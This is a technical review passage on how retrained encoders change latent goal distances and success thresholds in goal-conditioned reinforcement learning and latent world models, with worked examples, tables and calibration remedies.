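### Goal encoders in a maze

*Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Swaminathan, Gondha et al., 2026) provides the most direct data on retrained encoders for agents. It builds on contrastive reinforcement learning, in which one encoder maps a state and an action to a latent and a second maps a goal to a latent. Training pulls the latent of a state and action toward the latents of goals the agent went on to reach and pushes it away from those of other goals, so distance in this space is part of the training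 objective. The paper's method also gives the policy the direction and distance from the current position to the goal, computed with the goal encoder.

For each method, they trained five goal encoders in a U-shaped maze, where the shortest path between two positions often leads around a wall. They then compared latent distance with the true length of the shortest path for 100,128 pairs of positions. They also examined 2,336 pairs for which moving straight toward the goal is the wrong first step. For these, they checked whether the direction in which latent distance falls fastest matches the first step of a shortest path. The values after ± are standard deviations over the five encoders:

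| Measure | Contrastive reinforcement learning | Direction-conditioned method |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with path length | 0.471 ± 0.031 | 0.756 ± 0.041 |
| Rank correlation with straight-line distance in the maze | 0.456 ± 0.033 | 0.690 ± 0.034 |
| Correct first step | 64.7 ± 10.1% | 70.9 ± 4.5% |

Under contrastive reinforcement learning, the five encoders were almost equally accurate over the whole maze, but one standard deviation on either side of the mean covers 55 to 75% correct first steps. An encoder can thus order distances as well as its siblings do and still point the wrong way at more places. The spread was smaller for the direction-conditioned method, though five encoders per method are too few to tell whether that difference is real. (The ratio of the two variances is about 5, and a conventional test would require 9.6.)

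The spread comes from differences in training data as well as the encoder's seed, because each agent collected its own data on different paths through the maze. The goal encoder also received coordinates instead of images, so it did not have to learn to find the position in a picture. Retraining an image encoder on a fixed dataset could produce a larger or smaller spread.

### Equal accuracy does not imply agreement

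The figure of 0.471 ± 0.031 shows that the five encoders are about equally accurate, but their rankings could still differ. Suppose the true order of four states is 1, 2, 3, 4, and one encoder swaps the first two states while another swaps the last two. Each ranking has a rank correlation of 0.8 with the true order, but the two rankings have a correlation of only 0.6 with each other. If both encoders had swapped the first two states, each would still have a correlation of 0.8 with the true order, but their rankings would be identical.

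More generally, suppose that two encoders each have rank correlation r with the truth. One can split each encoder's ranks into a part that is linear in the true ranks and a remainder. If c is the correlation between the two remainders, the rank correlation between the encoders is

r² + (1 − r²)c

Agreement can range from 2r² − 1 to 1, because c can range from −1 to 1. If the remainders are unrelated, agreement is r².

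| Correlation of each encoder with the truth | Lowest possible agreement | Agreement if the remainders are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | −0.97 | 0.02 |
| 0.471 | −0.56 | 0.22 |
| 0.756 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.83 |

The second and third rows use Swaminathan and colleagues' averages. Even for their better method, these averages are consistent with two encoders agreeing almost perfectly, hardly at all, or anywhere in between. To guarantee an agreement of 0.9, each encoder would need a correlation of about 0.975 with the truth.

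World models often fall far short of that. *Reperesentation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026) reports rank correlations between latent distance and true state distance over 1.12 million pairs of frames per task. The correlations for LeWorldModel ranged from 0.00 on a cube-manipulation task to 0.52 in a maze, with 0.13 on Push-T (the value in the first row), while those for DINO-WM ranged from 0.46 to 0.85. Correlations as low as LeWorldModel's give almost no indication of whether retraining changes the distances.

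The last row of the table is the correlation that You and colleagues found within 12 pixels of one goal in TwoRoom. If a second seed were as accurate there, the two rankings would correlate at 0.66 or higher. Over the whole map, where the correlation with path length was −0.17, the lower limit is −0.94. Accuracy therefore guarantees agreement only close to the goal, the reverse of the pattern in the classifiers. But that region is of limited use, because You and colleagues already count the goal as reached when the dot is within 16 pixels of it.

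Latent distances from different seeds can be inaccurate far from the goal and still agree with each other. *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors* (2026) tested several very different encoders in mazes and found that latent distance was a reliable guide only near the goal in all of them, as was raw pixel distance. The paper attributes this to comparing two whole images when walls and corridors lie between them. If the images cause the errors, encoders trained with different seeds may well share them. They would then lead the agent into the same dead ends, and the remainders' correlation c would be close to 1.

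### The missing comparison in control tasks

None of these studies of agents compares how two retrained encoders rank the same states for the same goal. This gap is easy to miss because "seed" can mean different things. You et al. distinguish the seeds used to select pairs of start and goal, to run the planner's random search, and to train the world model. Their main success rates average over three seeds for the pairs and three for the planner, but use a single trained model. They report success for other training seeds separately, and their rank correlations also come from one model. Small error bars in such a study can mean that the test is repeatable, but they don't show that a retrained encoder would give the same distances.

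TwoRoom would be a convenient place to fill the gap. The grid used by You and colleagues has 1,882 positions that the dot can occupy. One could train LeWorldModel from several seeds, rank all the positions by distance to the same goal under each seed, and count the pairs that change order. Sorting those pairs by the difference in their true path lengths would show whether pairs with large differences change order less often than pairs with small ones.

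For tasks with too many states to list, *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) offers an adaptable test. The test takes 64 candidate action sequences at three stages of the planner's search: random sequences at the start, sequences from halfway through, and the best sequences at the end. At each stage, it correlates the candidates' latent cost with their real cost in the simulator. The random stage tests coarse ordering, and the final stage tests whether the latent cost can distinguish nearly optimal plans from one another.

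To measure the effect of the seed, one would replace the real cost with the latent cost under a second encoder. Both encoders should score the same candidates, including the best ones found by searching with each encoder. Running the candidates in the simulator and encoding the resulting images would keep the learned predictor's errors out of the comparison. It would also help to report how much the real outcomes of the final candidates differ. If the encoders rank two plans in opposite orders, the disagreement is harmless when the plans leave the cup a millimetre apart, but it changes the goal when one plan leaves the cup upright and the other tips it over.

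## Effects of latent dimension, architecture and normalization

Teams that retrain an encoder usually change more than the seed. They may add latent dimensions, switch to a newer network or replace a normalization layer, mostly to stabilize training or raise the success rate. Such a change can alter how the encoder orders states. It can also alter how consistent that ordering is across encoders trained with the same settings.

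### Latent dimension and agreement between seeds

The largest experiment on dimension concerns node embeddings, which represent each node of a network by a vector. Schumacher, Reichelt and Strohmaier (2026), in *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings*, ran five algorithms at eleven sizes from 4 to 4,096 dimensions. They repeated each setting 30 times on seven real networks, and with synthetic networks included they trained more than 150,000 embeddings. They then compared runs of the same size. The table gives the usual trends for two of their measures, the overlap of each node's nearest neighbours and the average cosine similarity after rotating one embedding onto the other:

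| Algorithm | Neighbour overlap as dimension grows | Cosine similarity after rotation as dimension grows |
|---|---|---|
| node2vec | Rises to a fairly high plateau | Stays very high |
| ASNE | Rises to a fairly high plateau | Falls, then recovers |
| DGI | Tends to rise, sometimes only slightly | Fairly high, often dips at large sizes |
| GraphSAGE | Low; rises to a peak, then falls | Often rises to a peak, then falls |
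| VERSE | Low; often peaks at a middle size | Falls from a high level, then partly recovers |

The trend depends on the measure as well as the algorithm. For VERSE, the similarity after rotation fell, while a third measure rose to a high plateau on all seven networks. This third measure compares a node's cosine similarities to its neighbours in one run with those in the other.

Some of the high similarity at the largest sizes may result from the number of dimensions alone. Two of the seven networks have only 2,405 and 2,708 nodes, fewer than the 4,096 dimensions. With many more dimensions than nodes, even random vectors are almost perpendicular, and any set of perpendicular vectors of equal length can be rotated onto any other. Neighbour overlap does not have this problem, so the gains of node2vec and ASNE on that measure are more convincing. Schumacher and colleagues tuned the algorithms'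 other settings at 128 dimensions and reused them at every size, so some of the instability at extreme sizes could come from unsuitable settings.

These results carry over to control only loosely. Node2vec, ASNE and VERSE learn a separate vector for each node. GraphSAGE and DGI are closer to an image encoder because they compute every node's vector with one shared network, but their neighbour overlap changed differently with dimension, so we can't assume that a larger latent space makes a reward more repeatable, or less. The dimension with the best agreement between runs was often not the one with the best predictions. A team that chooses the latent dimension by success rate alone may therefore pick one that gives less agreement between seeds than another would.

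### Fewer or more dimensions than the world has variables

Klindt and colleagues varied the latent dimension of LeJEPA encoders in simulated worlds where they knew the true number of variables. In one world, eight variables changed at the same rate. An encoder with fewer than eight outputs recovered some variables well and the others poorly, instead of compressing all eight into the smaller space. With four outputs, for example, it kept about half of the information.

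When all variables change at the same rate, the objective does not favor any set of four over another, and Klindt and colleagues leave open which ones an encoder keeps. Suppose that the encoder trained from each seed keeps M of the N variables at random. The squared distance between two states is then a sum of M terms, one for each variable kept, and two encoders have M²/N of these terms in common on average. For randomly drawn states, the two encoders' squared distances have an average correlation of M/N. (This calculation is not in the paper.) With four outputs and eight variables, the correlation is 0.5, and by the rough formula applied earlier to Mehrer and colleagues' classifiers, the two encoders would order about a third of random pairs of distances differently.

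In a real scene, encoders trained this way favour the slow variables, so different seeds may well drop the same variables. Changing the dimension could then matter more than changing the seed. For example, if the cup's tilt is the fifth-slowest variable, every encoder with five outputs might encode it, but none with four.

When the encoder had more than eight outputs, the surplus ones collapsed. With up to 16 outputs, the latents varied in only eight directions, so the distances should have been close to those of an eight-output encoder. With 32 and 64 outputs, the encoder lost one of the true variables on some seeds, and the results varied more from seed to seed.

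In another simulated world, with two variables, the encoder filled the surplus outputs with nonlinear functions of the two variables, so these outputs did not collapse. A linear function of the latents still recovered the variables well, but a linear function of the variables explained only 61 to 73% of the variance in the latents. The remaining variance also contributes to the distance between two latents.

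A one-variable example shows the effect on a goal ranking. Suppose the true state is a number z, and the latent is (z, (z² − 1)/√2), whose two coordinates have equal variance if z is a standard Gaussian. The goal is z = −1:

| State | True distance to the goal | Latent | Latent distance to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = −1 (goal) | 0 | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| z = 1 | 2 | (1, 0) | 2 |
| z = −2 | 1 | (−2, 2.12) | 2.35 |

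The first coordinate of the latent is z itself, so the encoder gets a perfect score on a test of whether it has captured the true state. But the state that is truly closer to the goal is farther from it in latent space.

Klindt and colleagues suggest finding the true number of variables, without knowing the variables themselves, from the participation ratio (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal directions of the latents. The ratio counts the directions, giving less weight to those with little variance. In both worlds it equalled the number of outputs up to the true number of variables and fell below it with one more output. A designer could retrain at several sizes and stop when the ratio falls below the number of outputs. It is unclear how well this would work for LeWorldModel on Push-T, because five numbers describe that scene (two 2D positions and an angle), but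 success dropped with fewer than about 184 latent dimensions.

### What fills the unused dimensions

LeWorldModel's 192 latent dimensions far outnumber the variables in such scenes, and its regularizer pushes the latents to vary equally in every direction. *Latent Projection for Latent Planning* (Jang and Ryoo, 2026) argues that noise therefore fills the directions that carry no useful signal, and the planner's distance weights this noise as heavily as the signal.

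If each seed filled the unused directions differently, the effect on the reward could be large. Suppose two encoders agree on 20 of their 192 dimensions, the other 172 are unrelated, and all dimensions have the same variance. Their squared distances between random states would then have a correlation of 20/192, or about 0.10, and for nearly half of all pairs of distances, the encoders would disagree about which is larger. This is a worst case, since different seeds may fill the extra dimensions with similar functions of the image.

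RIG's regularizer also uses a Gaussian, but unused dimensions should have little effect on its reward. RIG's encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each image, and the penalty is smallest when the mean is 0 and the variance is 1 for every image. LeWorldModel's penalty applies to the distribution of latents over many images. In RIG, a dimension that does not help reconstruct the image can therefore have a mean near 0 for all images. Such a dimension adds almost nothing to the distance, because RIG computes the reward from the means.

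Jang and Ryoo try to remove the noise from LeWorldModel without retraining it. They encode the recorded trajectories and fit a matrix A that predicts each latent from the previous one, z′ ≈ Az. If the latents always have a standard Gaussian distribution and the transition is linear, the part that A cannot predict has covariance

I − AAᵀ

A direction in which A multiplies the latent by λ has unpredictable variance 1 − λ². This variance is 0.02 for λ = 0.99 and 0.91 for λ = 0.3. The planner measures the distance to the goal only along the k most predictable directions. Jang and Ryoo choose k by success on separate validation episodes, and they restrict A so that the same directions are the most predictable over any number of steps.

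On a harder version of TwoRoom, with twice the usual planning horizon, keeping only k chosen directions raised success from 60.0 to 96.7%. In two other mazes, it raised success by 54.7 and 15.3 points. Keeping k random directions gave no comparable gain in these mazes. But Push-T needed all 192 directions, and on a robot-arm reaching task and a cube task, the chosen directions did no better than random ones.

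Jang and Ryoo also note that on most tasks, planning with a few latent directions, even random ones, worked about as well as planning with the full latent. They conclude that much of the latent is irrelevant to planning. The result is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because projecting onto random directions roughly preserves the order of distances even when every direction carries useful information.

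The projected distance may work better in TwoRoom both because it contains less noise and because it gives more weight to being in the right room. The image depends only on the dot's position, so the "noise" must consist largely of functions of position that change quickly as the dot moves. The most predictable directions are those that change slowly, and the slowest-changing feature of two rooms joined by a door is usually which room the dot is in.

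To test whether the effect depends on the regularizer, Jang and Ryoo retrained LeWorldModel on TwoRoom with three alternatives. They adjusted the settings so that planning with the ordinary distance would succeed about equally often:

| How training prevents collapse | Success with the full distance | Success with the projected distance |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel's Gaussian penalty | 60.0% | 96.7% |
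| Another Gaussian penalty (VISReg) | 40.0% | 98.7% |
| Penalty toward sparse, non-negative latents (RDMReg) | 58.0% | 94.7% |
| No penalty; the prediction target passes back no gradient | 52.0% | 52.0% |

The first and last encoders have similar success rates with the full distance, but the projection greatly improves one and does not improve the other. Their latents must therefore be arranged quite differently, though this is not visible in the ordinary success rates. The gain with sparse latents also suggests that the problem is not specific to a Gaussian target.

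Jang and Ryoo repeated the fit of A with three seeds but did not compare encoders from different seeds. One could compare them by ranking the same states under several retrained encoders, first with all 192 directions and then with only the most predictable ones. If the encoders' rankings agreed more in the second case, the other directions would be a source of the seed's influence, and the designer could reduce that influence by dropping them, without changing the training recipe.

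### Architecture and pretraining

An encoder can be good for control and still give poor distances to a goal. In a 2022 test by Ma and colleagues, some pretrained encoders did worse with a larger search budget, even though other researchers had used the same encoders successfully as inputs to control policies. Such policies, like classifiers, can learn to reweight the directions of the latent space.

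*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) is a newer comparison that changes the encoder and holds the rest of the planner fixed. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar trained the same kind of predictor on top of each of five released encoders, whose weights stayed frozen. From a point in an expert's demonstration of a simulated manipulation task, they compared the expert's next five steps with 100 random action sequences. For each sequence, the predictor generated the next five latents, and the score was the smallest cosine distance between any of them and the latent of the frame that the expert reached L steps later.

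The result is the percentage of random sequences that score better than the expert's. Alrasheed and colleagues call the largest L at which this is at most 10% the plannable range. They also report the range for a stricter and a looser cutoff:

| Encoder | How it learned | Range at 5% | Range at 10% | Range at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Matching its own outputs on images | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
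| V-JEPA 2.1 | Predicting latents of video | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Predicting latents of video | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| VideoPrism | Matching videos with text | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| VideoMAEv2 | Reconstructing pixels of video | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The encoders' ranking depended on the test. DINOv2 ranked first with five-step predictions but fourth in a harder test, where predictions had to reach as far as the target and the alternatives to the expert's actions were small variations on them rather than random actions. V-JEPA 2.1 was the most consistent, ranking in the top two in both tests and when the planner controlled the robot. Only three encoders were tested on robot control. DINOv2 did best with distant goals, V-JEPA 2.1 did best with subgoals five steps ahead, and VideoMAEv2 was last with both.

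When the predictor simulated 20 steps toward a target 20 steps away, three encoders ranked the expert's actions above all 100 random sequences every time, and the other two did so almost every time. The rankings differed between encoders when the alternatives were close to the expert's actions. This resembles the pattern across seeds, where large differences in distance were mostly stable and small ones were not, although here predictor errors may have contributed.

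Much of the difficulty of reaching distant targets is unrelated to the encoder. Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the learned predictor with the simulator, and the latent distance with the true distance of the robot's hand and the objects from the target, but the planner still looked only five steps ahead. Success fell from 92% for targets five steps away to 41% for targets twenty steps away, close to the learned model's 40% at twenty steps. Useful actions sometimes increase the distance at first, for example when the gripper has to move around an object before grasping it. Different encoders are likely to share this kind of error.

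The five encoders are all vision transformers of about the same size, but they differ in training objective, data and feature format, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of architecture. Each also comes from a single training run, so any difference between two of them includes any effect of their random seeds. Maes and colleagues came closer to isolating architecture when they replaced LeWorldModel's transformer with a ResNet-18, but they compared only success rates.

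### A rescaling that leaves predictions unchanged

Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two latents, is a common alternative to Euclidean distance. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that cosine similarity can be arbitrary.

Their example is a recommender system, which gives each user a vector a and each item a vector b and predicts the user's interest in the item by the inner product a·b. Let D be a diagonal matrix with positive entries. Multiplying every user vector by D and every item vector by D⁻¹ leaves all predictions unchanged, because

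(Da)·(D⁻¹b) = a·b

The cosine similarity of two items i and j becomes

bᵢᵀD⁻²bⱼ / (‖D⁻¹bᵢ‖ ‖D⁻¹bⱼ‖)

which does depend on D. For example, take a user and two items:

| | User | Item 1 | Item 2 | Predictions | Cosine of the two items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 4 and 2 | 0 |
| Item vectors' first axis doubled | (1.5, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | 4 and 2 | 0.6 |
| Item vectors' second axis doubled | (3, 0.5) | (1, 2) | (1, −2) | 4 and 2 | −0.6 |

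The three models make identical predictions, but the items are unrelated in the first, similar in the second and nearly opposite in the third. Steck and colleagues also construct a solution in which any two different items have a cosine similarity of zero. The Euclidean distance between the two items also changes, from 2 in the first row to 4 in the last. The rescaling is a special case of the freedom in Saxe and colleagues' linear networks.

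Whether training permits this rescaling depends on the regularizer. If the regularizer penalizes only the size of the product of the two tables of vectors, D cancels and any rescaling is allowed. If it penalizes the user and item vectors separately, rescaling changes the penalty, and the solution is unique up to rotation. Steck and colleagues cite evidence that the product penalty gives better predictions on new data, so choosing the regularizer by accuracy can make the similarities arbitrary. They also point out that a unique similarity may not be the one people want.

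A simulation of 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, with learned vectors of 50 dimensions, illustrates this. Three rescalings of one solution predicted equally well but gave visibly different patterns of item similarity, and the separate penalties gave yet another pattern.

Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the problem comes from the training, not from cosine similarity itself. If training requires every item vector to have length 1, rescaling generally breaks this requirement, so the optimizer cannot choose an arbitrary D. Normalizing the vectors only after training does not help, because the arbitrary rescaling has already changed their directions. Steck and colleagues would probably agree, since they had already listed training with cosine similarity as a remedy.

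The reply is right in most cases, but its proof has a gap. Bouhsine argues that only the trivial rescaling can preserve the length of every item vector. The items (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 are a counterexample. Multiplying the first axis by √1.5 and the second by √0.5 keeps both vectors at length 1 but raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.5.

More items with varied directions would rule this out. Because rotations are also unconstrained, training can stretch the space along any set of perpendicular directions, not just the coordinate axes. Describing such a stretch in k dimensions takes k(k + 1)/2 numbers, and each item of fixed length supplies one equation, so at least that many items are needed. That is 1,275 items for 50 dimensions, so the 1,000 in Steck and colleagues' simulation would not have been enough to fix the similarities. For 192 dimensions it is 18,528 different images,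 which a typical robot dataset can supply.

Requiring a neural encoder's latents to have unit length does not fix the angles between them, however many images there are. The encoder could rotate each point of the sphere about a vertical axis by an angle that depends on the point's height. All lengths would stay at 1, but the angles between points at different heights would change. To prevent this, the training objective has to depend on the angles. It does in Bouhsine's main examples, such as CLIP, which learns to give an image and its caption a high cosine similarity. Even then, several arrangements of the latents might reach the same value of the objective.

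Steck and colleagues show that accurate predictions do not make similarities meaningful. Bouhsine shows that training on unit-length vectors usually removes one important source of arbitrariness. A designer who uses cosine similarity as a reward should check that the encoder's training objective also used cosine similarity. Using it in both makes the reward more repeatable, though not necessarily closer to what the designer wants.

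### Distance formulas and normalization layers

For latents of length 1, cosine similarity and Euclidean distance give the same goal ranking, because

‖x − y‖² = 2(1 − cos θ)

where θ is the angle between x and y. The sizes of the gaps still differ, which can matter to a trained policy.

When latents vary in length, squared distance and cosine similarity can rank states differently. Suppose that LeWorldModel's latents follow a standard Gaussian distribution in 192 dimensions and the goal's latent has typical length. For random states, a third of the variance in squared distance to the goal comes from the length of the state's latent, which cosine similarity ignores. The correlation between the two measures is about 0.82 in magnitude. Close to the goal, they rank states almost identically, because only movement along the goal's latent, one of the 192 directions, changes the length much.

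The Mahalanobis distance, the weighted variant that did worse than Euclidean distance in RIG, uses the encoder's variances to give more weight to dimensions the encoder is more certain about. If the standard deviation is 0.1 for a dimension that records a cup's position and 0.5 for one that records its tilt, a difference in position counts five times as much as an equal difference in tilt. A cup that is 0.3 off in position is then closer to the goal by Euclidean distance than one that is 0.5 off in tilt, but farther by Mahalanobis distance (3 against 1).

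The weighted distance is appealing because minimizing it maximizes the probability of the goal's latent given the current image. Nair and colleagues do not explain why it did worse. One possible reason is that the encoder's certainty reflects what helps to reconstruct the image, which may be the position of the large robot arm more than that of the small puck. This is a single result with one kind of encoder, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

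Weighting the distance by the inverse of the latents' covariance over a fixed set of images would instead remove the effect of arbitrary rescaling. The distance would then stay the same under any invertible linear map of the latents, including every rescaling in Steck and colleagues' example. However, directions with very little variance would count as much as all others, so the distance may again include the kind of noise that Jang and Ryoo want to remove.

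*World Modeling Through Spectral Alignment* (Molin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests most directly how much these choices matter for planning. It introduces SpecWM, a world model with nearly the same architecture as LeWorldModel but a different training objective. The encoder learns latents whose inner products match a table of desired similarities between observations. In one such table, two frames of a recording are more similar the fewer steps lie between them. With similarities based on time, planning success rose from LeWorldModel's 52% to 68% on a cube task, from 49% to 77% on a scene with several objects, and from 29% to 51% on CALVIN, a third manipulation benchmark.

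LeWorldModel normally plans with Euclidean distance and SpecWM with cosine similarity, so Molin and colleagues tried both measures with both models, using three training seeds. The choice of measure made little difference to planning success. This is expected for SpecWM, because its encoder gives every latent the same length. The LeWorldModel result is more informative, but the goals were only 25 to 50 steps away, where the two measures should differ less than they do for random states.

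Molin and colleagues also compared two normalization layers in the small network that produces the latent. Batch normalization rescales each unit by its spread over a batch of images, while layer normalization rescales all the units together for each image. Planning success again hardly changed, but this evidence is weaker because they used only one seed per run. They did not compare goal rankings in either experiment, so the distances may have changed more than the success rates did.

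The table of desired similarities had a much larger effect. A linear function of the latents explained 96% of the variance in the cube's position when the similarities were based on the full simulator state, but only 8% when they were based on the robot's own joint readings. An encoder trained on the joint-based similarities could place two images close together even though the cube was in quite different places.

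Specifying the similarities could also reduce the influence of the seed. Molin and colleagues prove that if the table covers all pairs of observations, and the encoder has enough dimensions and matches the table perfectly, the directions of the latents are unique up to a rotation or reflection. Since all latents have the same length, every seed would give the same distances between those observations. The time-based version lacks this guarantee because it specifies similarities only between frames of the same recording. Encoders trained from two seeds could match those similarities equally well and still give different distances to a goal image from another recording.

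## Why success thresholds do not carry over to a retrained encoder

A success threshold is a fixed latent distance, so retraining the encoder can change which states count as successes even when the new encoder ranks them in the same order. Whether it does depends on the scale of distances near the goal.

The thresholded reward is 1 within a latent distance ε of the goal and 0 elsewhere. To choose ε for their robot arms, Davchev and colleagues encoded successful demonstrations and measured the latent distance between states m steps apart. They then set

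ε = μ + kσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of those distances and k is a chosen constant. They used m = 10 for two tasks, about a second of motion at the speed their policies ran, and m = 5 for the two hardest. A state therefore counts as a success if it is roughly as close to the goal as two moments of a demonstration a second or half a second apart.

The choice of m affected learning even with a single encoder. Demonstrations move slowly through delicate stages, so with m = 1 many measured distances were tiny, and the resulting ε was too small to include some states that should have counted as successes. A large m made ε so large that failures were rewarded, which slowed learning.

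Some agents apply one threshold to a whole series of encoders. In *Imagine Beyond!*, Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2025) kept training a variational autoencoder while the agent learned, at first every 5,000 steps and later every 10,000. The agent used a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which made learning more stable. To evaluate the agent, they measured success by its true position, which a robot with only a camera does not have access to. In a 6-by-6 maze, for example, the agent succeeded if it was within 0.15 units of the goal.

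Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-JEPA*, note that separately trained copies of their world model are not interchangeable, even though all have 192 latent dimensions, because the model does not rescale latents to unit length before measuring distances. Rescaling alone would not let a threshold carry over, because typical angles between latents also differ from encoder to encoder. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) gives an example from caches that reuse a stored answer when a new question resembles an old one. A cosine threshold of 0.55 was reasonable for one text encoder, where random pairs of questions had a similarity of about 0. With a second encoder, random pairs averaged 0.69 to 0.76, so nearly every pair passed.

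### Ten states and one threshold

Suppose the designer wants the cup upright and at most 1 cm from its mark. Two new example encoders give ten states these distances to the goal:

| State | Correct? | First encoder | Second encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, 0.3 cm off | Yes | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Upright, 0.5 cm off | Yes | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Upright, 0.8 cm off | Yes | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Upright, 0.9 cm off | Yes | 0.9 | 0.5 |
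| Upright, 1.3 cm off | No | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Tipped over on the mark | No | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Upright, 2.5 cm off | No | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Upright, 4 cm off | No | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Upright, 6 cm off | No | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Upright, 8 cm off | No | 8.0 | 9.4 |

Both encoders rank the ten states identically. A threshold of ε = 1 classifies every state correctly with the first encoder, but with the second, the cup 1.3 cm off and the tipped cup wrongly count as successes. An agent could then earn the full reward by knocking the cup over. If the designer had tuned ε to 0.6 on the second encoder and then used it with the first, the cups 0.8 and 0.9 cm off would wrongly count as failures. A threshold that is too strict makes rewards rare, and the agent may learn nothing.

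Comparisons of text encoders also show similar rankings but different scales. For 18,785 pairs of idioms in *G-IdiomAlign* (2026), the similarity scores from two encoders had a rank correlation of 0.784, but the number of pairs above a fixed threshold differed substantially. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026), a cosine of 0.8 corresponded to a human similarity rating of 0.763 with one encoder and 0.189 with another. *An Approach for Embedding-Guided Function Reuse Detection in Embedded C Software* (2026) calibrated a threshold for each of several encoders and found a 1.73-fold spread.

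These encoders differ in much more than their seed, so two encoders trained with the same recipe but different seeds would probably differ less. LeWorldModel's Gaussian penalty also keeps the overall scale nearly constant, but it does not determine the much smaller distances around a goal. The two encoders in the table, for example, both have a mean distance of 2.59 but need different thresholds.

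### Three ways to reset the threshold

One remedy is to express ε as a multiple of a typical distance and recompute that distance after retraining. This works if retraining scales distances near the goal by the same factor as the typical distance. In the example, retraining leaves the mean distance unchanged, so ε stays at 1 and there are still two mistakes with the second encoder. The median, which depends less on the far states, falls from 1.45 to 0.8. Scaling by the median gives ε = 0.55, which results in no mistakes.

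Davchev and colleagues' formula is a remedy of this kind, because doubling all the latents doubles μ, σ and ε. It also measures distances over short segments of motion, which should follow the scale near the goal better than distances between random states would. It can still fail if a new encoder increases latent distances during the arm's free motion but not during the final insertion. The formula would then raise ε even though the distances between a plugged-in cable and an unplugged one had not grown.

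A graded score has the same problem. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) proposes the reward exp(−d/τ), where d is the average squared distance to the nearest successful reference states and τ is a scale set separately for each task. Doubling all the latents multiplies d by four, so a score of 0.8 drops to 0.41 unless someone resets τ.

A second remedy is to keep the percentile fixed. In the example, ε = 1 accepts the nearest 40% of states under the first encoder, so the designer picks an ε that accepts the nearest 40% under the second. Any value between 0.5 and 0.7 does this, again with no mistakes. The method works under any stretching of distances that preserves their order, but it assumes that both encoders score the same reference states and rank them the same way around the cutoff.

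The reference set needs enough states near the goal. If only three of 1,000 recorded frames show success, the threshold depends on the exact distances of a few frames. The same percentile may also not suit every goal. If the designer accepts the nearest 1% of 10,000 frames but only five show a rare goal arrangement, at least 95 of the 100 accepted frames are failures. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* used this remedy to raise its cosine threshold from 0.55 to 0.85 for the second encoder. According to the paper, this makes the comparison meaningful but does not show that the matches are valid under either encoder.

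The third remedy is to label some states as successes or failures and choose ε for a target error rate. For one goal, the false-positive rate is

FPR(ε) = (failures closer than ε) / (all failures)

and the designer takes the largest ε that keeps this rate below a chosen limit. Labelled successes alone are not enough, since they show only how many successes the threshold rejects. Low rates also require many labels. Even if none of 300 labelled failures falls within ε, the true false-positive rate could still be about 1%, by the usual 95% confidence limit.

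Calibration also assumes that the labelled states resemble those the agent will produce. Zhang, An and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning for Transductive Threshold Calibration in Open-World Recognition* that standard calibration methods often fail on new classes of images, whose distances follow a different distribution. Their alternative also uses the unlabelled test images, by training a network to predict which of them belong to the same class. Success thresholds have a similar problem, because an agent seeking reward may reach states that nobody thought to label.

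None of these remedies repairs a changed ranking. Suppose a third encoder gives the same distances as the second but barely registers tilt, and so places the tipped cup at 0.35 instead of 0.9:

| Rule for ε | Second encoder | Third encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Keep ε = 1 | Accepts 2 failures | Accepts 2 failures |
| Scale by the mean distance | Accepts 2 failures | Accepts 2 failures |
| Scale by the median distance | No mistakes | Accepts 1 failure, rejects 1 success |
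| Accept the nearest 40% | No mistakes | Accepts 1 failure, rejects 1 success |
| Use labels and allow no false positives | No mistakes | Rejects 2 successes |

Every threshold rule accepts the states up to some point in the ranking and rejects the rest. The third encoder ranks the tipped cup ahead of two correctly placed cups, so any threshold that accepts those two also accepts the tipped one. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* converts each encoder's similarities to the scale of human ratings, so that one threshold selects pairs with nearly the same precision under every encoder. This calibration has the same limit because it never changes the order of two pairs.

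A classifier trained on the latents, like the one Protopapa and colleagues added to their reward, can do more than a threshold because it uses the whole latent instead of a single distance. It could learn to reject the tipped cup under the third encoder if the latent still contains any trace of the tilt. It needs labelled examples too, and a new encoder requires a new classifier.

### One threshold for many goals

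A single threshold can be strict for some goals and lenient for others, even with one encoder. Image search has the same problem with different classes of images. A distance that separates matching coats from other coats may accept many T-shirts that do not match. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Threshold-Consistent Margin Loss for Open-World Deep Metric Learning*, call this threshold inconsistency. For each class and threshold, they combined the false-accept rate (FAR) and the false-reject rate (FRR) into one score:

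U = 2(1 − FAR)(1 − FRR) / ((1 − FAR) + (1 − FRR))

Their measure of inconsistency is the average squared gap between each class's score and the overall score, over a range of thresholds.

In a comparison of many image encoders with different training losses, architectures and batch sizes, higher accuracy went with more consistent thresholds among the less accurate encoders, but with less consistent thresholds among the most accurate ones. This is a correlation across quite different encoders, but it is a reason not to choose an encoder by accuracy alone if its distances will be compared with a fixed threshold.

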